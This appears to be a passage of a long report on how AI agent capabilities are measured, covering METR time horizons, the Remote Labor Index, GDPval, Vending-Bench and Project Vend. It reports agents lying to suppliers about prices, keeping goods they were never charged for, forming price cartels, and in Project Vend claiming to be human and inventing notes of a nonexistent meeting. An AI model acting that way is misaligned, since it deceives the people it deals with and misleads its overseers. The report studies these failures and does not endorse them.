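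Human times are also imprecise. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of tasks with the longest listed times, which probably makes the strongest models' horizons too long. METR's adjustment for this is very uncertain, with plausible reductions ranging from 0% to 60%.

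There is also a bias in the other direction, because METR averages only successful human attempts and ignores the hours people spent on tasks they failed to finish. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons were 28% to 47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. But if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the listed times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for the easy ones, which would distort the trend itself. This possibility remains untested.

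Even if the human timings were perfect, a tenfold increase in human time may not always make tasks harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 models to estimate how hard the 228 tasks were for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4, at under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in that period relative to later progress.

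### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 METR considered even the revised suite nearly saturated. Saturation makes the confidence interval around a time horizon very wide, rather than pushing scores close to 100% as it does on most tests. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that forecast already seemed much too conservative.

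In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so METR has few failures on very long tasks from which to estimate where the model's success rate drops below half.

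The interval for Mythos Preview includes the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, but this doesn't mean the two models are equally capable. Both attempted the same tasks, so errors in the task lengths affect both, and a direct comparison is more precise than either horizon alone. METR could still rank very strong models this way, at least until they passed almost every task, but it could no longer usefully estimate how long a task they could handle.

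### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR then turned to other kinds of evidence. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. The task was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a challenge to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

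METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. The assessment used internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Scores on Anthropic's AECI benchmark measure had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence.

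Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

This kind of assessment addresses whether AI is speeding up real research, which a time horizon can't measure. But it is harder to check, because nobody outside can reanalyze the redacted evidence, whereas other researchers can download the time horizon data and refit the curves, as Fithian and ErnestScribbler did. Comparing Anthropic with another company would also require similar access to both.

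### A new suite, with tasks that need judgment

On November 20, METR published new results and a new task suite. The suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is still exponential on some kinds of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

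Models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, a job its own staff do, and the staff considered none of the results useful. Newer models showed signs of improvement. Opus 5.5 and other recent models reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

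Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but they make the human baseline harder to obtain. Paying several experts to work on a task for a day is expensive, and a month would cost about 20 times as much. METR estimated the lengths of most of its earlier long tasks, and the lengths of the new ones are estimates too. The judgment tasks also need human graders, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

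### Tidy tasks and real work

The time horizon chart has become one of the best-known pieces of evidence about AI progress. The tasks behind it have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and none of them require negotiating with a colleague or working out what a client wants. They don't support the conclusion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart to suggest this.

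METR largely accepts this criticism. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Maintainers likewise refused to merge about half of the passing patches in SWE-bench Verified. METR therefore warns against taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that AI can do a professional's daily work.

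Data from AI companies now give some idea of the gap. *Research acceleration* (2026), an OpenAI study, examined how the company's own researchers use agents. OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original suite, as Newsroom America reported.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal results from OpenAI and Google with projections based on METR's chart. The projected 80% horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

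The ratios are less certain than the general point. The 26.7-hour horizon was converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and was not measured by METR. It is also well above 16 hours, where METR considered its own measurements unreliable. A high success rate is especially hard to reach on real requests, because some may be impossible as written. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

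Even so, 12 minutes is much shorter than the 70 minutes METR had measured at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Some of the gap may come from how the companies measured their horizons, but it is so large that METR's figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary research work someone can hand to an agent.

### Whose working time?

METR times skilled people who have an average of about five years of relevant experience but are new to each task. An employee who already knows the codebase might finish much faster. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as something a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It also acknowledges that its listed times are probably longer than an expert would need for similar work in a regular job.

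This makes the comparison fair in one sense, since the agent also starts without background knowledge. But it favors the agent if the reader would otherwise give the work to an experienced employee. The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their absolute length. If prior knowledge cut every task's human time in half, every horizon would be half as long and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would change only if background knowledge saved proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, which seems plausible for work on a large, unfamiliar codebase.

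METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

The choice of tasks affects the measured horizon even within machine learning. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems and estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly three times METR's figure. A reported horizon is therefore incomplete without the name of the task suite. The rate of improvement is fairly similar on the two suites, with a doubling time of about five months on WeirdML and 131 days on METR's tasks.

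### How much the agent can spend

An agent's result depends on its token limit. With more tokens, it can test more ideas, fix more of its mistakes and sometimes finish a task it would otherwise have abandoned. Evaluators who set different limits can therefore report different time horizons for the same model. METR reduces this problem by checking that agents had enough tokens, but how many are enough is a judgment, particularly on optimization tasks, where more work can nearly always improve the result.

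The horizon also leaves out how much an agent's successes cost. If one agent completes half of a set of tasks that take people eight hours, at $5 per attempt, and another completes half of them at $2,000 per attempt, both have an eight-hour horizon. Only the first is clearly cheaper than a person.

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes costs. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. Researchers estimate how much progress people and agents can each make on a given budget, counting human labor, tokens and computing for experiments, and then find the budget where the two curves cross.

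METR illustrated the idea with the NanoGPT speedrun, where it estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. If that cost stayed constant and an agent could find a 5% improvement for $1,000 but then made no more progress, the agent would be the better choice for small budgets. People would match its 5% improvement at $12,500 and do better with more money, so that amount would be the expenditure horizon.

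The expenditure horizon suits problems where success is a matter of degree, which pass-or-fail scoring handles badly. But it needs good cost estimates for both humans and agents, and METR's agent runs were still preliminary. Changing token prices also complicate comparisons over time. If tokens become cheaper, an agent's horizon gets longer even if the model is the same, so evaluators would have to recalculate old results at current prices to distinguish improvements in models from drops in price.

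## Paid work judged against a professional's: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index compares an AI agent's work with a person's, whereas METR's time horizon only uses human working time as its unit. The agent gets a project that a freelancer has already completed, and human graders decide whether the agent's version is at least as good. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

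The best agent scored 2.5% when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI launched the index in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

### 240 freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that didn't suit a standardized test, such as local photography, which requires physical presence. They advertised in the remaining 43, asking freelancers for samples of past work. The 358 people they hired supplied 550 projects for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checks, and with a few dozen additions from other sources, the index had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis.

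The professionals reported their own hours and prices.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete | 28.9 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Price | $633 | $200 |

The means imply a rate of about $22 an hour. The largest projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

Each project consists of a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the input files, along with a list of file formats that the graders can open. In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a stone with a different cut. The agent gets a reference image and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold.

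### Would a client accept it?

Three people independently compare each of the agent's deliverables with the professional's, and the majority decides. They pass a deliverable if they think it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does and a "reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had found detailed checklists inadequate, because a design could meet every requirement and still look amateurish.

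Each judgment took 11.4 minutes on average, so grading one agent on all 240 projects takes about 137 hours of human work.

The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds because nearly all the deliverables failed. Two graders who each passed 3% of them at random would agree 94.2% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

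In about 400 evaluations, the graders found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent produced an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

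So few deliverables passed that the automation rate barely distinguished the agents. The researchers also showed graders pairs of AI deliverables and asked which was closer to being acceptable. They used the answers to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. They set the professionals' rating at 1,000. The best agent, Manus, rated 509, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 411.

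### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The sampling error of an automation rate *p* on *n* projects is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), if the projects are a random sample of similar work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, describes 230 of the projects as a private test set and ten as public examples. But the published rates match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so they appear to include the public examples.

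| Agent | Published | Automation rate | Projects passed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 | 2.6 |
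| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | 3.2 |

Fable 5.2's 95% interval runs from about 35% to 47%, and its lead over Opus 5.5 is nearly five standard errors. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one project. At launch, the six agents had passed between two and six projects each, so their ranking meant very little.

For the first set of results, the index's developers ran the agents and had trained workers and subject experts grade their work. The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Scale Labs ran the human grading. The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page that doesn't name the graders and refers readers to a separate document for the methods. Three of the four models in that comparison are Anthropic's. Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort, while the other three ran at their highest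 available setting.

The agents' working conditions also improved. Their budget per project rose from $30 in 2025 to $50 by July 2026, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. By then they had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor where needed, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The July update includes no results for older models under these conditions, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models.

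US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model's pass rate at that point was 16.1%, and it would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the remaining projects. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 passes out of the full 240.

An agent that can do a project may still cost more than a professional. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every project, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950, compared with the professionals' average price of $633. The actual cost was probably lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budget high enough that most projects wouldn't use all of it.

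Mazeika and colleagues do measure savings, with a metric they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which the total cost of all 240 projects falls if a client uses the cheapest successful option for each one. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent can complete only the second, for $50. The total falls from $1,000 to $850, so autoflation is 15%. But the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the agent's work. A real client would pay for both, because they can't know in advance which projects the agent will get right.

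### GDPval's blind comparisons

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also compares AI deliverables with professionals' work. It reported that the best models were approaching industry experts in quality, whereas in the Remote Labor Index, published the same month, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects.

The main reason is probably that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. Many involve writing, research or administration, and the result is often a document or a spreadsheet. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index include far more design, video and 3D work, which agents did badly in 2025.

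GDPval's experts compare two deliverables without knowing which one came from a person. But the Remote Labor Index labels the professional's work as the reference, so graders know which version is the AI's. This could make them stricter or more lenient. Blind grading avoids the problem unless graders recognize the AI's style.

### When a model does the grading

Expert graders are expensive, so Artificial Analysis built a version of GDPval that uses language models as judges. The firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives models a command line and web access, then derives Elo ratings from blind comparisons of their outputs. In June 2026 the firm replaced the first version's single judge with a rotating panel of three models and set the rating of the human experts' work at about 1,000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

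The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported that Claude Opus 5 was later rated 1,861, more than 100 points above Fable 5. Taken literally, these ratings mean that Fable 5 would beat a human expert in roughly 98% of comparisons, but human graders considered its work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of freelance projects. The difference in judges can't explain the whole gap because the tasks are also very different. Still, a rating this high is better evidence of which model the judges prefer than of how often an employer would prefer the AI's work.

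To test the effect of the judge, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both deliverables in the appropriate software and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers set its threshold so that it passed about as many deliverables from four older models as human evaluators had, then used it on two newer models.

| Models | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
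| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

If the judge graded all 240 projects, it passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people passed 15. People had therefore rejected at least 28 of those 43. The judge accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's bad work, compared with at most about 3% of the older models'. Because these rates differ, a constant correction would not fix the judge's scores, as with Petri's experimenters.

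The model judge still ranked the agents mostly correctly, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. A model judge is therefore useful for checking whether one agent is better than another, but much less useful for estimating how much work agents can do.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to agents' difficulty operating professional software. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge can notice this only by opening the model and inspecting it. The new setup may have made the problem worse, because the newer agents had already revised their work to satisfy an AI critic, which might miss the same faults as the AI judge.

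GDPval's automated grader came closer to human judgment. According to the Center for AI Safety, it agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. OpenAI still doesn't consider the grader a full replacement for experts.

### The professional's work as a yardstick

Keeping the professional's deliverable lets graders compare a 2030 model's work with the same ring or floor plan used in 2025. The brief and the grading question can also stay the same. But the graders may change, or become stricter as they get used to better AI work. Scale Labs could check for this by mixing some of the 2025 deliverables into new batches.

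A worker who scored 100% would be much better than an ordinary professional. If a second freelancer of equal skill did all 240 projects, their work would pass about half the time if there were no ties, and somewhat more often if there were. Nobody has measured this rate for the index, so it is unclear how far Fable 5.2's 41.3% is from human level. The comparison may also be too hard, because freelancers chose which samples to sell and probably picked some of their better work.

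The index covers only some remote work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

The project list is also fixed, so it can leak or become too easy. Most of the projects are private, but developers could buy similar ones to train on. At the $41 that Mazeika and colleagues paid per sample, 10,000 samples would cost about $410,000, a small sum for a leading AI company. The index can still measure improvement, since even Fable 5.2 failed 141 of the 240 projects.

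Adding longer projects might not make the index harder for agents. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall as projects took professionals longer, unlike on METR's software tasks. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

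Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to a client or working in a team. An agent therefore can't ask about an unclear brief or fix a draft after the client has seen it. Allowing either would probably raise some scores. But an agent that does well with a complete brief may do badly when a client changes the requirements halfway through.

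## Environments that change during the test: Vending-Bench, Project Vend and EvoPathBench

In the Remote Labor Index, as in most benchmarks, nothing an agent does on one project affects the next. But in many jobs, earlier decisions affect later ones, and conditions change. A shopkeeper who orders too much stock in March has less money in April, and a supplier who was reliable for months may go out of business.

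A test that resets after every task can show how often an agent makes mistakes, but not what happens afterwards. An agent that gets 99% of its decisions right has only about a 13% chance of making 200 decisions without a mistake, so the outcome depends mostly on whether it notices and repairs its mistakes. Resetting also erases what the agent has learned, so the test can't show whether the agent's notes are still useful months later or have gone out of date.

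### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated business made up of simple tasks. Its authors' company, Andon Labs, tests AI agents. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It searches for wholesalers, orders from them by email, sets prices and collects the cash. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to do physical work such as stocking the machine.

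Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can skip to the next day. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about the suppliers. It also sets each product's normal price, its normal sales and how strongly sales respond to price. A formula then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

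A run uses about 25 million tokens, but the model's context holds only the most recent 30,000. The agent can save other information in a scratchpad and two databases. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth over five runs, at $2,218, but it increased its net worth in only three of them. In its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

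The failures usually began with a small mistake. In one run, Sonnet received a supplier's email with a delivery date and tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. Instead of waiting a few hours, it announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another run, o3-mini typed its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them worked.

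Limited memory doesn't seem to be the main reason the models stopped selling. On average, Sonnet stopped 51 days after its 30,000-token window filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window. Across nine models, the correlation between when memory filled and when sales stopped was only 0.17, though nine averages are too few to rule out a moderate link.

The human baseline was one person who played for five hours and finished with $844, compared with an average of $907 for o3-mini. But the person's run covered 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's runs averaged roughly 107. Per day, the person made about $5.10 in profit and o3-mini about $3.80. Sonnet still led, at about $14.

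### A full year and tougher suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* removes this problem by giving every model a full simulated year unless it goes bankrupt. Only the final bank balance counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing. It also draws on the company's experience with real vending machines. Suppliers may overcharge or try to swap the goods, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version.

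The leaderboard gives averages over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three models with six runs each. These are some of the results as of late September.

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 21.9 |
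| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 16.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 10.8 |

The test is far from saturated. By a rough calculation, a good strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's average.

However, the scores may no longer measure quite what they did in 2025. The original test measured whether models stayed coherent, and its weaker runs collapsed. According to Andon Labs, the top models now work at a steady pace all year and get good prices, either by negotiating hard or by finding better suppliers. If the leading models rarely collapse, their scores probably differ more because of buying skill than coherence.

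The balance also includes money an agent made by cheating. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about a fifth lower than they really were. In another run, a supplier matched a quote Opus had invented. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, since the company says GPT-6 Astra never lied. But a model that becomes more honest could lose money and appear less capable than before.

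### Competitors in the same market

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can undercut one another, trade or cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance. The three models from September played four games against one another.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
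| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

Grok finished $1,300 ahead of Opus when each played alone but slightly behind it in the Arena. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. This alone is weak evidence that it is the best of the three models, because if they were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of four games a third of the time. The solo results and the size of GPT-6 Sol's lead strengthen the evidence.

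Arena scores also depend on which other models are playing, since a price cartel needs at least two willing members. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games and broke 11 truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. A rival that tries to fix prices with Opus would therefore face a different market after the upgrade, even if the rival hadn't changed.

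### A real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested an agent with real customers, who can argue, unlike simulated ones that respond to prices through a formula. For about a month in 2025, the agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesalers.

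The shop lost money, largely because the agent was too accommodating. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. After a joking request for a tungsten cube started a trend, it bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

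Around April 1, the agent claimed to be a person and said it would make deliveries wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes about a meeting that never happened, in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and afterward returned to normal. Anthropic could not determine what triggered the confusion or how the agent recovered.

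Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes a much better business, with branches in New York and London and few weeks at a loss. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before placing an order. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request.

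A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

The agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to fix a price in advance for onions they would buy in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a guard for less than California's minimum wage. Another employee won a vote on the chief executive's name by claiming, without evidence, to have a whole department's support. The shopkeeper then confused the name with the job and announced that an employee had become chief executive.

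These problems involved law, employment and authority, which a simulation of stock and prices covers only if its designers think to include them. Project Vend was better at finding such failures than at measuring progress. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions during the project without clearly separating the phases, and the employees who were its customers grew tired of pressing for discounts. The improvement was real, but it is impossible to tell how much of it came from the newer models, or to retest the old one with the same customers.

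ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Andon Labs has since tried to regain some of this repeatability by copying real businesses into simulations, which it calls "digital clones". It also reports that a Gemini agent lost $6,000 running a café in Stockholm before a GPT agent replaced it. Comparing their results would be unfair because the GPT agent inherited whatever the Gemini agent had left behind. With a clone, both could start from the same day, although the customers after that point would again be simulated.

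Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* instead has agents start real companies. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses on its page had made 12 sales in total, and all were losing money. A business with no sales had the smallest loss, $18, while one with four sales had lost $177. This early on, ranking the businesses by profit mostly rewards the agents that have spent the least.

### Changing one thing at a time

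*AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer business simulation, points out that a final balance also gives little indication of why an agent succeeded or failed. For example, an agent might have learned to negotiate early in the test and forgotten how later. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced EvoPathBench in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* to track one ability through a series of controlled changes.

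EvoPathBench tests agents that save memories, written skills or working rules after each task and use them later. The underlying model and its tools stay the same, so only the saved material can change. The tasks are short trading exercises based on records from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and on generated data with similar patterns. They cover six kinds of market, including one where prices tend to drift back to their usual level after moving away from it.

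Each agent goes through a stream of five learning tasks. Before the first task and after each one, the researchers freeze a copy of the agent's saved material and test the copy on separate tasks that it can't learn from. This gives six measurements of the same ability. There are 1,800 streams of three types.

- **Accumulation.** All five tasks come from one kind of market. The tests then use new tasks from that kind of market, some with different opponents or a different presentation of the data.
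- **Interference.** Two tasks from one kind of market come first, followed by three from other kinds. Testing the first kind before and after those three shows how much the agent has forgotten.
- **Reversal.** The agent learns a rule from three tasks, then sees two tasks in which the rule has changed. The researchers test it under the new rule before it has seen any examples, then after one and after two.

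As a control, an agent that saves nothing takes the same tests. All figures below are relative to this control. Higher is better for every measure except forgetting.

| Method | Similar tasks | Altered tasks | Average forgetting | Change after two tasks under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | −0.21 | +0.28 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | +0.53 | +0.41 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 | −0.22 | +0.62 |
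| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.31 | +0.72 |

The first three methods write and revise skill documents, while the last draws a rule from each task. SkillOpt and SkillGrad improved on familiar tasks but did worse than the control when the tasks changed. SkillBoost improved on both kinds of task, but the same seven researchers developed it and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

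Forgetting was uncommon but sometimes severe. SkillOpt's score fell in 20.8% of the retention tests, by an average of 5.6 points, while the control's fell in 23.6%, by an average of 3.1 points. The control had saved nothing that it could forget, so its drops reflect ordinary variation between runs. A study without a control could have mistaken this variation for forgetting.

In the reversal streams, no method's improvement was statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The ranking in the last column of the table is therefore unreliable, and the study doesn't show that any of the methods can adapt to a changed rule.

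The results are uneven partly because agents are poor at choosing which lessons to keep. Stricter checks on new skills cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, mainly by letting fewer changes through. But the agents then missed a better option 16.5% of the time, which never happened under the looser rule.

EvoPathBench gets this control by keeping its tests short, with five learning tasks of three decisions each. Running a business for a year is very different, and methods that work over five updates may fail over hundreds.

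### How many runs are enough?

EvoPathBench can give two methods exactly the same test task, so researchers can compare them task by task. Vending-Bench can also start every model from the same state, but the runs soon diverge. One agent might find a cheap supplier in the first week while another pays too much and can't afford its next order, and by summer they are managing different businesses. Two runs of the same model can diverge in the same way, so evaluators can compare only averages over many complete runs.

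The number of runs they need depends on the spread *σ* (the standard deviation of the final balance) and on the true difference *Δ* between two models. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

*n* = 15.7(*σ*/*Δ*)²

The leaderboard lists a margin after each model's average balance. For the top ten models, these margins range from $373 to $2,094, and a typical one is about ±$1,300. The standard deviation across runs, *σ*, is about $1,300 if the margins are standard deviations, but about $2,900 if they are standard errors of a five-run average, which would make the variance about five times as large.

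| True difference | Runs per model if *σ* is $1,300 | Runs per model if *σ* is $2,900 |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 2 | 9 |
| $2,000 | 7 | 34 |
| $1,000 | 27 | 133 |

The smallest numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes that evaluators know the spread. With five runs, evaluators can reliably detect a difference of about $2,300 on the first reading or $5,200 on the second. In the five-run leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra led Opus 5 by $4,333, but every other gap between neighbors in the top ten was under $1,400. Most of those ranks could easily change if Andon Labs repeated the runs.

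A one-year Vending-Bench run costs about $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra, so 27 runs would cost nearly $22,000. With GPT-6 Sol, at $104 per run, the same 27 runs would cost about $2,800.

Averages are also a poor guide to rare failures. If a model fails in one run out of five, five runs have a 33% chance of all going well, and evaluators need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To someone who wants to leave an agent in charge of a business, the share of runs that fail may matter more than the average profit, so evaluators should report every run's final balance.

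Running the test more times can't correct for changes in the simulator. Models look for suppliers on the internet, where prices and companies change between tests. In the original version, the suppliers' replies also depended on GPT-4o, and a different model might have bargained harder. As with Petri's experimenters, evaluators who change such a component need to retest some earlier models. In Arena games, the rivals also change, so a fair comparison of two models would require each to play many games against the same opponents.

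## Real-world tasks studied one at a time: the CRUX project

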